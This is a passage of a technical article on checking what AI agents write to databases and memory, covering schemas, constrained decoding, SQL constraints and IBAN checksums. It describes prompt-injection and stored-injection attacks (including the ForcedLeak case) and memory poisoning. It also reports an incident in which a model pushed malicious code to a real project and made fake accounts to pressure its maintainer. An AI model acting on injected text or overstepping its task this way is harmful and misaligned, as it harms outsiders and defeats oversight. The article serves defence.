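# Validating what AI agents write to lasting storage, and the risk of poisoned data

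## What it means for an agent to write data that lasts

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. A tool is a function in ordinary software, such as a database query or an email service. The model uses it by generating a tool call, which contains the tool's name and the values to pass to it. Many of these calls store lasting data, such as a row in a database, a file, a calendar entry or a note for the agent's own later use. Other programs, people and agents then act on that data. Validation means checking such a write before anyone relies on it, and much of the subject comes from database engineering and computer security.

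Agents write more than they used to. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show how often anyone calls a tool after installing it, so the figures indicate the direction of change more reliably than the volume of use. Most action tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing files, though some trade or move money.

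### Sessions and persistent stores

An agent works in sessions, each a single bounded run. During a session, the model has a working context made up of instructions, documents and tool results, which the software discards when the session ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep state, calls the traditional kind of agent episodic. Such an agent takes a task, calls tools, delivers a result and resets. Its safety is fairly easy to reason about, because a clean prompt and authorised tool calls are enough to make it behave well.

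That reasoning fails once the agent has a persistent store, which is anything it writes to that outlives the session. Examples include databases, files, caches, outside services such as a mail server or a code-hosting site, and memory stores, which are collections of notes that the agent's software searches and loads into later contexts. Ding and colleagues also count task lists, permissions and saved credentials as state that crosses from one session to the next. In one of their examples, a months-old summary overrides fresh evidence only because the search ranks it higher. *Agentic Transaction* (2026), which proposes bringing database guarantees to agents, notes that an agent's state is scattered across its conversations, tool responses, files, databases and external services. Anyone who wants to check or reverse what an agent wrote therefore has to look in several places.

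### The path of one write

For example, a company that pays a few hundred suppliers might use an agent to read their emails. When a supplier is new or has changed its details, the agent proposes a record with four fields.

| Field | What it holds | What reads it |
|---|---|---|
| supplier_id | the company's own identifier for the supplier | payment system and second agent |
| iban | the International Bank Account Number to pay | payment system and second agent |
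| amount_limit | the largest payment allowed without a person's approval | payment system and second agent |
| note | free text, such as "invoices arrive quarterly" | second agent |

The payment system is conventional software with no language model. The second agent prepares invoices for payment and loads the whole record into its context.

When an agent receives an email saying that a supplier has changed banks, the model starts the write by generating a tool call as text, usually in JSON, a common format for named fields and their values. At this stage the record is only a proposal. Constrained decoding already operates here, blocking every token, or small unit of text, that would break the required format. A program outside the model then parses the text into typed values, a string for the iban and a number for the amount_limit. The later checks depend on this parsing. An article on agent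 security from the technical publisher O'Reilly explains why: if an agent asks in prose for somebody to approve an invoice, only another language model can interpret the request, which brings back the uncertainty.

The proposed write next goes to the write gate, which is code outside the model that every write must pass before the system stores or sends it. The gate can compare the record with a schema, a machine-readable statement of which fields a record has and which types and values they may take. A record that conforms is schema-valid, even if its content is false or not permitted. The gate can also look up the agent's permissions, or call a write-time filter, which is a classifier, rule or model that evaluates the record's meaning. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* recommends similar layers of checks. Syntactic checks cover types, lengths and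 missing fields, semantic checks look for injected instructions and forbidden content, and contextual checks test whether the input fits the current task.

If the record passes, it goes into the store. *MemTX* (2026), a design for agent memory, borrows the distinction databases make between writing a change and committing it. A database can hide a written change from other readers until the checks have finished. Without that separation, the second agent could read the new iban while the gate was still checking it.

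The saved record may then go unused for weeks. *MemTxn* (2026), a different proposal despite the similar name, describes assistants that save facts and task state for decisions made hours or sessions later. When the supplier's next invoice falls due, the payment system looks up the supplier_id and reads the iban, but not the email. It has no record of where the iban came from unless somebody also stored its provenance, which identifies the sources, agent and session that produced it.

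The last step is the action, here a bank transfer. *MemTX* gives refunds, bookings and emails as examples of irreversible actions that one agent takes based on what another wrote. Viewed on its own, the session that prepares the payment does nothing wrong, since its instructions are clean and it has authority to prepare payments to suppliers. The problem arose weeks earlier and is now stored in a database row. Research has paid this part of the path less attention than it deserves. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found that they concentrated on accumulating and retrieving state, with less on governing or recovering it. They present the collection as a map of the field, not a full census, and title their discussion of validation "the missing gate".

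### How an agent becomes compromised

A compromised agent is one whose writes serve an attacker or an unauthorised aim, whatever the cause. The definition is based on the writes because the gate receives a proposed record but no reliable account of why the model proposed it. Three causes matter in practice.

The best known is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. In the supplier example, the text would be in an email or an attachment, which anybody with an email address could send to the supplier inbox. The O'Reilly article traces the weakness to the way language models take in text. The operator's instructions, the retrieved documents and the tool results all reach the model as one stream of tokens, and no hardware boundary separates the trusted parts from the rest. The article cites an academic experiment in which a single email induced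 a model to send out SSH keys, the credentials for logging in to servers, in up to 80% of trials. That figure is the top of a range and is little guide to how any particular model would behave.

The problem may also lie in the agent's memory or in the model itself. Poisoned data is stored data that is false or contains instructions, and that leads later readers to act wrongly. Suppose the agent's memory contains a note from last month saying that a supplier's bank changes need no confirmation. The agent could then accept a single forged request among today's honest emails without checking it. Ding and colleagues observe that the attacker's session may have ended long before. Poisoning a model means tampering with its training data, for example so that a particular input triggers hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models,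 worked on this with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and reported in October 2025 that such attacks may be easier than people had believed.

The remaining cause requires no attacker. A model may pursue its assigned task by means that nobody authorised. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a simulated hacking challenge, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined the most severe case for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). In that case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused,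 and AISI's *Incident Report* records no resulting real-world harm.

The incident closely matches the path of a write, with the code-hosting site as the persistent store, the submitted change as the proposed write, and a human maintainer as the gate. One agent also left accounts and instructions on the site, which later agents in the same evaluation found and used.

Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the attack in simulation, editing the model's summary of its earlier work to state that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Once about four such statements had been added, Mythos 5, when questioned directly, more often than not called the attack harmful and out of scope. It still continued the attack in every observed sample, even with 16 statements added. An agent's correct answers about what it may write are therefore weak evidence of what it will write. The experiments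 covered only cybersecurity challenges, so it is unknown how far this applies to office work. Models also differ widely. Across 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none, although the newer Anthropic models also recognised more often that they were in an alignment test.

### Honest error and attack

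Many wrong records come from agents that nobody has compromised. A model might misread a digit in a scanned letter or attach the right IBAN to the wrong supplier. Stein distinguishes misuse by malicious people from agents' own mistakes, which can also do serious damage. Stein cites agents in live use that deleted databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

For validation, errors and attacks differ mainly in how the bad values are distributed. Errors fall among the possible values without regard to the checks, so a check that rejects most possible values will reject most errors. An IBAN, for example, has two check digits, set so that the whole string, converted to a number by a fixed rule, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. A single misread digit always breaks this property, and a randomly garbled string keeps it only about one time in 97. If one record in 200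 had a randomly garbled IBAN, the check would cut that to roughly one in 19,400. An attacker, however, enters the number of an account he controls, which always passes because a bank issued it with the right check digits.

Limits on amounts have the same weakness. The O'Reilly article includes a sample policy for a procurement agent, with a hard ceiling of $50,000 per invoice, human approval above $10,000, and payment only to vendors on an approved registry. The gate rejects an invoice for $1.2 million, but an attacker who knows or guesses the thresholds will ask for $9,900, which needs no human approval. The vendor registry is then the main protection. The registry is itself a persistent store, and if an agent updates it, the attacker does better to target the supplier record than the invoice.

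Real errors are less random than the arithmetic assumes. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same errors, and a model that misreads a certain number format will misread it for every supplier who uses that format. But these errors do not adapt to a company's checks, so the company can run the checks on last year's errors and get a fair estimate of how many of next year's will get past them. This test cannot estimate how many attacks will get past the checks, because an attacker can vary a record until one version passes.

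### Four questions about a record

Suppose the gate receives a record with a known supplier_id, an iban with correct check digits, an amount_limit of 9,900 and a note reading "bank details confirmed by phone". The record is well formed, which the gate can determine from the record and the schema alone.

The record is true only if the account belongs to the supplier, and nothing in the record can establish that. Somebody has to check with the bank, or call a number that was on file before the email arrived. *MemTxn* rejects edits that no source supports, which would stop a model from inventing an account number, but not from copying a forged IBAN out of a forged email, because the email counts as a supporting source.

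Another check is whether the writer was allowed to write the record, and even a true record can fail it. The company may let the agent edit notes but reserve bank details for the finance staff. The gate should then refuse the new iban even if the supplier really has changed banks. The O'Reilly article argues that defenders should rely mostly on this kind of check. Detecting malicious instructions is an open-ended problem because attackers can disguise them in endless ways, while checking a permission or a dollar limit gives a definite answer. The argument is sound for agents with narrow permissions. The check helps much less when the agent's job is to update bank details, because the agent then has permission to write the attacker's iban too.

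The risk from a stored note depends on how its readers use it. The payment system ignores the note, but the second agent loads it as text and may take "confirmed by phone" as a reason to skip its own confirmation, or follow an instruction if the note contains one. Something similar happened on Salesforce's Agentforce platform in a case called ForcedLeak, which the security firm Noma disclosed in September 2025. Researchers placed instructions in the description field of a public web form for sales enquiries. The text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry. The agent then followed the instructions and sent customer data to an outside server. The entry was well formed, since the field accepted free text, and its writer had permission to submit it, but it was dangerous because the agent treated the text as instructions. Security researchers call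 this stored prompt injection, since the text takes effect in a later session than the one that saved it.

The same record can therefore be safe for one reader and dangerous for another. Ding and colleagues propose labelling each stored item with its authority (what permits it to influence an action) and its actionability (whether it counts as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or an executable commitment). The company could then mark the note as evidence only, so that it could never authorise a payment by itself. Software outside the model must enforce the label. Ding and colleagues find that current agents largely lack this enforcement, so nothing in them prevents an expired permission from authorising a tool call.

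## Checking the form of a record against a schema

The write gate's simplest check is whether a record is well formed. Agent software usually writes its schemas in JSON Schema, a standard language whose keywords set rules for types, lengths, required fields and the patterns that text must match. A schema for the supplier record might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
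    "supplier_id":  {"type": "string", "pattern": "^S[0-9]{5}$"},
    "iban":         {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{2}[A-Z0-9]{11,30}$"},
    "amount_limit": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 10000},
    "note":         {"type": "string", "maxLength": 200}
  },
  "required": ["supplier_id", "iban", "amount_limit", "note"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Each `pattern` is a regular expression, a notation for describing text. The symbols `^` and `$` stand for the beginning and end of the value. A `supplier_id` must be an S followed by five digits. An `iban` must be two capital letters, two digits and then 11 to 30 capital letters or digits. The `additionalProperties` line forbids any field that the schema does not list.

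Suppose that supplier S00417 really banks at GB82WEST12345698765432, and that the agent proposes one of these records:

```
A  {"supplier_id": "S00417", "iban": "GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32",
    "amount_limit": "9,900", "note": "new bank"}

B  {"supplier_id": "S00417", "iban": "GB82WEST12345698765432",
    "amount_limit": 9900, "note": "new bank", "approved": true}

C  {"supplier_id": "S00417", "iban": "DE89370400440532013000",
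    "amount_limit": 9900, "note": "new bank"}
```

Record A breaks two rules, because its iban contains spaces and its amount_limit is text instead of a number. A person would understand both values, but the payment system might crash on them or misread them.

Record B has the right values but also an extra field, `approved`, so a validator using this schema rejects it. Without the `additionalProperties` line, the record would pass, and if the database had an `approved` column, the agent would have approved its own change. Web developers call this fault mass assignment.

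Record C passes every rule, although the account belongs to somebody else. A check-digit test would not catch this either, because the digits are correct. That test belongs with the business rules in ordinary code, since JSON Schema has no keyword for calculating check digits.

### Constraining the model as it writes

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding intervenes just before the software picks a token.

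The program that does this, called an engine, starts by converting the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules for producing the permitted texts. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes a conversion in which an object with fixed fields becomes a chain of rules, each leading to the next field. A list of variable length becomes a rule that refers to itself, and a choice between types becomes a set of alternatives.

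During generation, the engine keeps track of its place in the grammar. Once the model has written `"amount_limit":`, the grammar calls for an integer, so only tokens that can start an integer are legal. The engine turns this into a mask, which has a 1 for each legal token and a 0 for every other. It multiplies the model's probabilities by the mask and divides by the total that remains, so that they add up to 1 again:

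$$p'(t) = \frac{m(t)\,p(t)}{\sum_{u} m(u)\,p(u)}$$

Here p(t) is the model's probability for token t, m(t) is the token's entry in the mask, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only four tokens have any probability at this point:

| Token | Model's probability | Mask | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` (opening a piece of text) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| `9` | 0.30 | 1 | 0.83 |
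| `1` | 0.06 | 1 | 0.17 |
| `null` | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The legal tokens had a total probability of 0.36, so the one that had 0.30 now has 0.30 divided by 0.36, or 0.83. The software draws a token from the new probabilities, adds it to the text, moves to the next place in the grammar and repeats these steps until the record is complete. The mask prevents the model from writing the amount as text, as in record A, which it would probably have done otherwise.

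The division can also make unlikely values likely. In the table it multiplies the surviving probabilities by about 2.8, but if the legal tokens had a combined probability of only 0.01, it would multiply them by 100. A continuation the model rated very unlikely could then become the only one available. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a model that is about to write 89,000 with a comma. The engine blocks the comma, the model continues with zeros, and the result may be 890000, which is a valid number but ten times too large.

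Missing information causes a similar problem. If the email contains no account number, the grammar still requires an `iban`, so the model will write a value in the right format. The schema's author can avoid this by allowing `null` or by giving the model another way to report that the information is missing.

Requiring fields in a fixed order can reduce a model's accuracy. JSON allows an object's fields in any order, but a grammar that permits every order grows very fast as fields are added. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove in *DConstrain* that a finite-state machine for an object with k required fields needs at least 2^k states, which is 16 for the supplier record and over a million for 20 fields. Earlier exact engines for diffusion language models, which fill in several tokens at once, therefore fixed the order. When Cao and colleagues allowed any order for one such model, DiffusionGemma,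 its accuracy on a benchmark of tool calls rose from 37.27% to 81.56%. Every output was schema-valid under both settings.

### Checking afterwards and trying again

A validator at the write gate checks the finished record against the schema, so a rejected record wastes the computation used to generate it. Constrained decoding avoids this waste and sometimes saves time too. When the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the name of the next field, an engine can insert it without running the model. On function-call schemas, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token for Guidance, an open-source engine that does this, against 15.4 for the same model without constraints. Outlines, another open-source engine, took 30.3.

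A company needs the validator even if it uses constrained decoding. The constraints are applied where the model runs, and the gate receives only the resulting text, so it cannot check that they were switched on. The validator also covers records from other writers, such as an older agent or a maintenance script, and it can apply parts of JSON Schema that the decoding engine does not support.

When the validator rejects a record, the software can use a retry loop, returning the error to the model and asking for a corrected version. This suits mistakes like those in record A, where the error can identify exactly which field to change. The gains vary widely. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) compares first-attempt and final accuracy for four kinds of record. With plain JSON, accuracy rose from 18.6% to 43.8% on company records, the hardest kind. It did not improve on user, order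 and invoice records, which started between 81.9% and 94.8%.

Retries also waste money when the model did not cause the fault. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of connecting a model to a Python program. In a small test of retries, three of the six made more calls to the model, up to an average of 2.2 per task, but produced no more valid records. If the connecting software handles the schema wrongly, it will probably do so again on the next attempt.

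The retry loop is also a security risk, because each rejection gives a compromised agent information about the rule it broke and the loop gives it another attempt. Detailed errors are reasonable for types and missing fields, which the schema reveals anyway. When a write breaks a permission or fraud rule, the gate can refuse it without explanation and keep the reason in its own log. The gate should also limit attempts and keep the rejected versions. If an iban changed between two attempts at the same record, a person should look at it, even if the final version is schema-valid.

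### What providers and the Model Context Protocol require

Model providers offer constrained decoding under several names, and some settings with similar names guarantee much less. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* distinguishes the feature of that name from the older JSON mode. JSON mode guarantees only valid JSON, so records A and B would both be acceptable. Structured Outputs also holds the output to the schema. The guide tells developers that they don't need to validate or retry badly formatted responses, but it also lists cases in which the output may not match the schema. The model may refuse a request for safety reasons, or the response may reach its token limit and break off. Software that writes to a store has to treat both cases as failed writes.

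Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes an equivalent setting, `strict: true`, which a developer adds to a tool's definition. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Claude without constraints can leave out required fields or use inconsistent types even after careful prompting. Neither company supports all of JSON Schema. When OpenAI launched its feature in August 2024, the programmer Simon Willison noted that every object had to forbid additional properties and every field had to be required. The ban on additional properties is useful here because it excludes record B. Requiring every field is riskier because it encourages invented values unless the schema also permits `null`.

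*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of schemas that developers place in the prompt, observes that how strictly vendors' own structured-output modes enforce a schema varies by vendor and version. A company that relies on such a mode should rerun its tests whenever it changes model.

The Model Context Protocol does not specify how the model generates its output, but it sets rules for tools. In the specification of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers, the programs that provide tools, to validate all tool inputs and apply access controls. Each tool has an input schema and may also have an output schema. If there is an output schema, the server's results must conform to it, and the client, the software on the agent's side, should check that they do. The server reports an invalid input as an ordinary tool result marked as an error, and the client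 should pass this result to the model so that the model can correct the call and retry.

A tool whose server skips validation will still work in normal use, so people may not notice the omission. A company can check for this by sending records A and B to a test copy of the tool, both through the agent and by direct request. The direct request is needed because constrained decoding in the agent would hide the server's failure to validate.

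### Settings that quietly weaken a schema

A schema can look complete and still accept almost anything, usually because of a default. The most common case is that JSON Schema allows additional properties unless the schema forbids them, so a schema that only lists four fields also accepts a fifth. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends forbidding additional properties in the schema for a tool that takes no parameters, and warns that the shorter `{"type": "object"}` accepts any object. Its example schema for a weather tool lists only a location field and does not forbid others.

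Fields are optional by default as well. The `properties` keyword sets rules for a field if it is present, and only `required` makes it compulsory. Without the `required` line in the supplier schema, an empty record would be valid. A misspelt keyword has a similar effect, since most validators ignore keywords they do not recognise. Writing `maxlength` for `maxLength` would remove the limit on the note without producing an error.

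Type coercion happens when a program converts a value to the expected type instead of rejecting it. For an integer field, many validation libraries will convert the text "9900" to the number 9900. This is convenient and usually harmless, but some conversions can produce the wrong number. JavaScript's parseInt function stops at the comma in "9,900" and returns 9. The text "9.900" means nine thousand nine hundred in much of Europe, but many programs read it as 9.9. If the gate has to convert values, it should do so before validation and then store the converted record. Otherwise it may approve one value and save another, a fault closely related to disagreements between parsers.

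A JSON Schema pattern matches if it fits any part of the text, so patterns need the anchors `^` and `$` at the start and end. Without them, the iban field would accept a whole paragraph that contained an account number. The payment system would probably reject that value, but the second agent would load all of it into its context.

The `format` keyword names a kind of text, such as a date or an email address, but in the current version of the standard, validators treat it by default as a comment on the field and don't enforce it. A developer who replaced the iban pattern with `"format": "iban"` would get no check even with enforcement on, since the standard defines no such format. Test results can also depend on whether format checks are on. Geng and colleagues switched them on for their benchmark, whereas Cao and colleagues left them off in an audit that used schemas from the same collection.

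Free text is the most serious weakness for stored prompt injection. Without `maxLength`, the note could hold several pages. The 200-character limit makes the note easier for a person to review, but leaves ample room for an instruction. A stricter design replaces the text with an `enum`, a fixed list of permitted values such as "quarterly", "monthly" and "one-off". The second agent would then never load a sentence the model had copied from an email. The finance staff would lose some flexibility, but could keep longer comments in a field that no agent reads.

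Rules can also disappear before a schema reaches the provider. A Model Context Protocol change proposal opened tool schemas to the full vocabulary of JSON Schema, including alternatives and conditional rules, but the providers' strict modes accept only part of it. Some software deletes whatever the provider does not support. The documentation for the adapter library ractogateway lists the keywords it strips before sending a schema to OpenAI, among them `pattern`, `format`, `minimum`, `maximum` and `maxLength`. Stripping the supplier schema this way would leave only the four field names, their types and the ban on extra fields, so the supplier_id and iban could be any text and the amount_limit any whole number. The provider's guarantee would cover only this reduced schema, so the gate has to validate against the original.

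A schema from an untrusted party, such as an outside tool server, is also untrusted input, because its descriptions enter the model's context and its rules determine which records pass validation.

### How much of a schema the engines enforce

In January 2025, Geng and colleagues published the first large comparison of engines on schemas from real software. They collected 9,558 schemas from sources such as GitHub and Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, and tested six engines on most of them. Their main measure, empirical coverage, is the share of schemas for which an engine's output complied. The table gives this share for three of the eight sets of schemas they tested.

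| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (schema in prompt only) | 90% | 65% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% |

The open-source engines all ran the same one-billion-parameter model, so OpenAI's figures are not directly comparable. The low scores also have different causes. Outlines often exceeded the 40-second time limit, while OpenAI rejected most of the large schemas. In the hardest set, OpenAI complied with every schema it accepted. Rejection is the better failure for a write gate because the developer finds out at once.

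An engine that accepts a schema but enforces only part of it is more dangerous than one that rejects the schema. Geng and colleagues tested for partial enforcement with the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid examples in 45 categories. XGrammar let at least one invalid example through in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. But Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar.

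These results are nearly two years old, and the engines have changed since. More recently, an engine built by Cao and colleagues converted 81.4% of 5,754 schemas from the same collection. Most of the 1,072 failures involved features that the engine did not support, such as some combinations of rules. This figure is not directly comparable with those of Geng and colleagues, who counted compliant outputs rather than converted schemas.

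Cao and colleagues also gave a 2026 version of XGrammar 305 schemas that their own engine had rejected, and it accepted 298. For at least 124 of these, they found JSON that XGrammar would permit but the original schema forbids. An older version made the same mistake on 123 of the 124. In one case, the schema required an object, but XGrammar accepted the bare number 0. All 305 schemas used difficult keywords for combining rules, so the proportion can't be applied to ordinary schemas, and the test did not measure how often a model would write the forbidden text. It does show that an engine can accept a schema without fully enforcing it.

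The structured-output modes of commercial services also have limits. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 35 PDF documents and five schemas. With the schema in the prompt, 51% of the outputs were valid, compared with 37% in the providers' structured-output modes. Most of the drop came from a schema for CVs, which produced 26 valid outputs in 42 attempts by prompting but was rejected by all three providers in structured mode. A developer whose schema is rejected will probably simplify it until the provider accepts it, and the gate then has to enforce the rules that were removed.

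### Valid records with wrong contents

Record C was false because somebody lied to the agent, but a model can also produce a false record from an accurate document. In their main experiment, Shapiro and colleagues ran 5,400 trials on business tasks such as reading invoices and answering questions about company policy, and 68.4% of the outputs were schema-valid. The extraction task produced 1,194 schema-valid outputs, of which 642, or 54%, scored below the study's quality threshold.

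Half of the valid records were flagged, but they were not necessarily seriously wrong, because a single mismatched field could put a record below the 0.99 threshold. The average extraction score in the three best setups was between 0.89 and 0.92. Shapiro and colleagues call the flagged records candidates for review, since no person had yet confirmed the errors. The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the documents were synthetic.

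The 68.4% is harder to interpret. Two of the six setups had validity of essentially 100% throughout and a third had 99.8%, while the plain software kit, with no added framework, had 33.3% on three of the five tasks. The experiment ran each case three times, so validity of almost exactly one third suggests that two of every three runs failed regardless of content. In a smaller test with one run per case, the same plain kit reached 100%. The most likely explanation is a fault in the setup, so the comparison between frameworks should carry little weight. The finding about valid records with low scores is more reliable because it excludes invalid outputs.

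Some errors pass because the schema requires too little. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) describes a task that needed two tool calls, a web search and an email. The schema required at least one call, so the smallest model's output passed with only the search. Requiring two calls would have caught this error. Another model made both calls and received full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." No length or type constraint would reliably catch an error like that.

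The constraints may also cause errors. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 200 requests to schedule a meeting. All the outputs were schema-valid, whether the prompt alone specified the format or the engine enforced the schema. However, 91.5% would have created the right meeting with the prompt alone, compared with only 48.0% under enforcement. In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, the only mistake was the length of the meeting. One request for 30 minutes became 180, which the schema allowed because it required only a whole number of at least 1. This concentration of errors suggests a problem in generating that particular field, so a different schema might lead to far fewer errors.

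Ray found a smaller loss of accuracy in a wider set of puzzles. Across three models with fewer than two billion parameters, enforcing an answer-only schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%, although one of the three, SmolLM2, improved. In a related model with three billion parameters, the largest Ray tested, the share of correct answers fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

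Other tests of small models suggest the opposite. Chavan's study tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Constraints improved the content of four and left the fifth, which already had a perfect score, essentially unchanged. Geng and colleagues saw small gains or no change on reasoning tasks with an eight-billion-parameter model. Their schema put a reasoning field before the answer field, so the model could work through the problem first. This may explain why their results differed from Ray's, which came from an answer-only format.

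Larger models can also lose accuracy when their output is constrained, but size alone does not predict which models will. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B (405 billion parameters) fell from 92.5% in plain JSON to 35.0% with constrained output, while a seven-billion-parameter coding model improved. Ferguson and colleagues found that GPT-5's score on credit agreements dropped from 86.9% to 70.0% in structured mode. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro improved slightly on the same documents, and GPT-5 itself rose from 0% to 32.3% on research papers. Those scores count an invalid output as zero, so they mix changes in form with changes in content. The models are also a generation or more behind those on sale at the end of 2026.

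A company can measure the effect for its own agent by running the same cases with and without constraints and counting the records that are valid but wrong. Ray recommends this, and also suggests letting the model solve the task in free text before it fills in the schema. In a small trial, four models answered correctly 40.7% of the time this way, against 26.8% when they had to answer directly in the schema. At least 99% of outputs were valid with both methods. The supplier agent could likewise write out which account the email names, and where, before it produces the record. This might reduce misreadings of honest emails, but it would not protect against forged ones.

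## Checking the content of a record and closing other routes to the store

Record C passed every rule in the schema even though its account belonged to somebody else. To reject it, the write gate needs information from outside the record, such as the supplier's current bank details or an answer from the supplier. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* puts such checks in a layer behind the model's own constraints. This layer covers rules that relate one field to another, facts in other systems, and values unavailable to the model. Some of these checks can run in the database, and the rest belong in the gate's code.

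### Rules inside the database

The company could keep its payment details in a table like this one, written in SQL, the standard language for relational databases:

```sql
CREATE TABLE supplier_account (
  supplier_id   text    NOT NULL REFERENCES supplier (supplier_id),
  iban          text    NOT NULL UNIQUE,
  amount_limit  integer NOT NULL CHECK (amount_limit BETWEEN 0 AND 10000),
  confirmed_by  text    REFERENCES finance_staff (staff_id),
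  CHECK (amount_limit <= 2000 OR confirmed_by IS NOT NULL)
);
```

A `CHECK` constraint restricts the values a row may contain. The first one is a range check, which stops a limit of 9,900 from becoming 99,000 through an extra zero but would let 500 become 5,000. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat catalogue from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes an attack that makes a booking agent reserve 500 seats instead of one. A maximum of nine seats per booking would block that call, but an attacker who knew the maximum could still reserve nine.

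The second `CHECK` covers two fields, requiring any limit above 2,000 to have the ID of the finance staff member who confirmed it. Rules across fields catch records whose values look reasonable separately but not together, such as a contract that ends before it starts. This `CHECK` is useful only if the agent has no permission to fill in `confirmed_by`, since it could otherwise copy a real staff ID from an old record.

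`REFERENCES` declares a foreign key, so the value must already exist in another table. This prevents the agent from storing payment details for a supplier it has invented. The agent can still attach them to the wrong supplier, and the check does not stop an attacker who impersonates a real one. A foreign key also accepts suppliers the company no longer uses if their rows are still in the table. *Data Quality Gates for Agentic Write Paths*, a blog article on agents that change data, gives the example of an agent that reorders from a supplier whose contract has ended, because it never checked the field that marks the record as deleted.

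A `UNIQUE` constraint on the IBAN prevents two suppliers from having the same one. An attacker who wants to redirect payments for 20 suppliers then needs 20 bank accounts. The constraint would also reject two subsidiaries that legitimately share an account, so the company would need a way to handle exceptions.

A database applies these constraints to every program that writes to the table, which the gate's own code cannot do. But as with JSON Schema, some defaults weaken them. A `CHECK` passes if its result is unknown, which happens when a field is null, so the `NOT NULL` on amount_limit is necessary. SQLite, a small database common in local software, ignores foreign keys until the program switches them on for its connection. A developer can find both faults by trying to insert, for each rule, a row that breaks it.

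### The IBAN checksum in numbers

The checksum needs a few lines of ordinary code. For S00417's real account, GB82WEST12345698765432, the program moves the first four characters to the end, which gives WEST12345698765432GB82. It then replaces each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z, so that W becomes 32, E becomes 14 and so on:

$$3214282912345698765432161182$$

Dividing this number by 97 leaves a remainder of 1, so the IBAN passes.

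Suppose the model misreads the last digit of the account as a 3. Six more digits follow it in the long number, so the number grows by 1,000,000. Dividing 1,000,000 by 97 leaves a remainder of 27, so the remainder for the whole number rises from 1 to 28 and the gate rejects the record.

One wrong digit changes the number by a whole number from 1 to 9, multiplied by a power of 10. Because 97 is prime and divides neither 10 nor that whole number, the remainder after dividing by 97 always changes. Swapping two different neighbouring digits changes the number by nine times their difference, multiplied by a power of 10, which 97 does not divide either. If the model swapped the last two digits of S00417's account, the remainder would be 49.

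The German account number in record C becomes 370400440532013000131489, which also leaves a remainder of 1, but passing the checksum shows only that somebody copied the number correctly.

### Comparing with the current value

The gate can check the existing row before it allows a change, to prevent an agent from overwriting a newer value with an older one. For example, an agent might load a supplier's record at 10:00 and write it back at 10:05, undoing a correction that a member of staff made to the iban at 10:02. To prevent this, each row can have a version number that goes up with every change. The agent has to send back the version it read, and the gate refuses the write if the row has changed since then. This check doesn't hinder an attacker, because a compromised agent can read the latest version first.

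Comparing a record with the existing row also shows how large the change is. Record C moves S00417's account from Britain to Germany and sets a limit of 9,900. If the old limit was 1,000, the gate could hold the record for a person to review because it changes the country, because it multiplies the limit by almost ten, or because it changes the account and the limit together. Genuine suppliers sometimes move to banks abroad, so automatic refusal would block some legitimate changes.

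An attacker can get around a rule about large changes by making small ones. If the gate allows rises of up to 10% a day, an attacker can raise a limit of 1,000 to about 9,850 in 24 days. The gate should compare each new value with the last one a person confirmed, as well as with yesterday's. OWASP describes the same tactic against agent memory, where an attacker gradually alters a security system's memory until the system treats malicious activity as normal.

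### Confirmation from a second source

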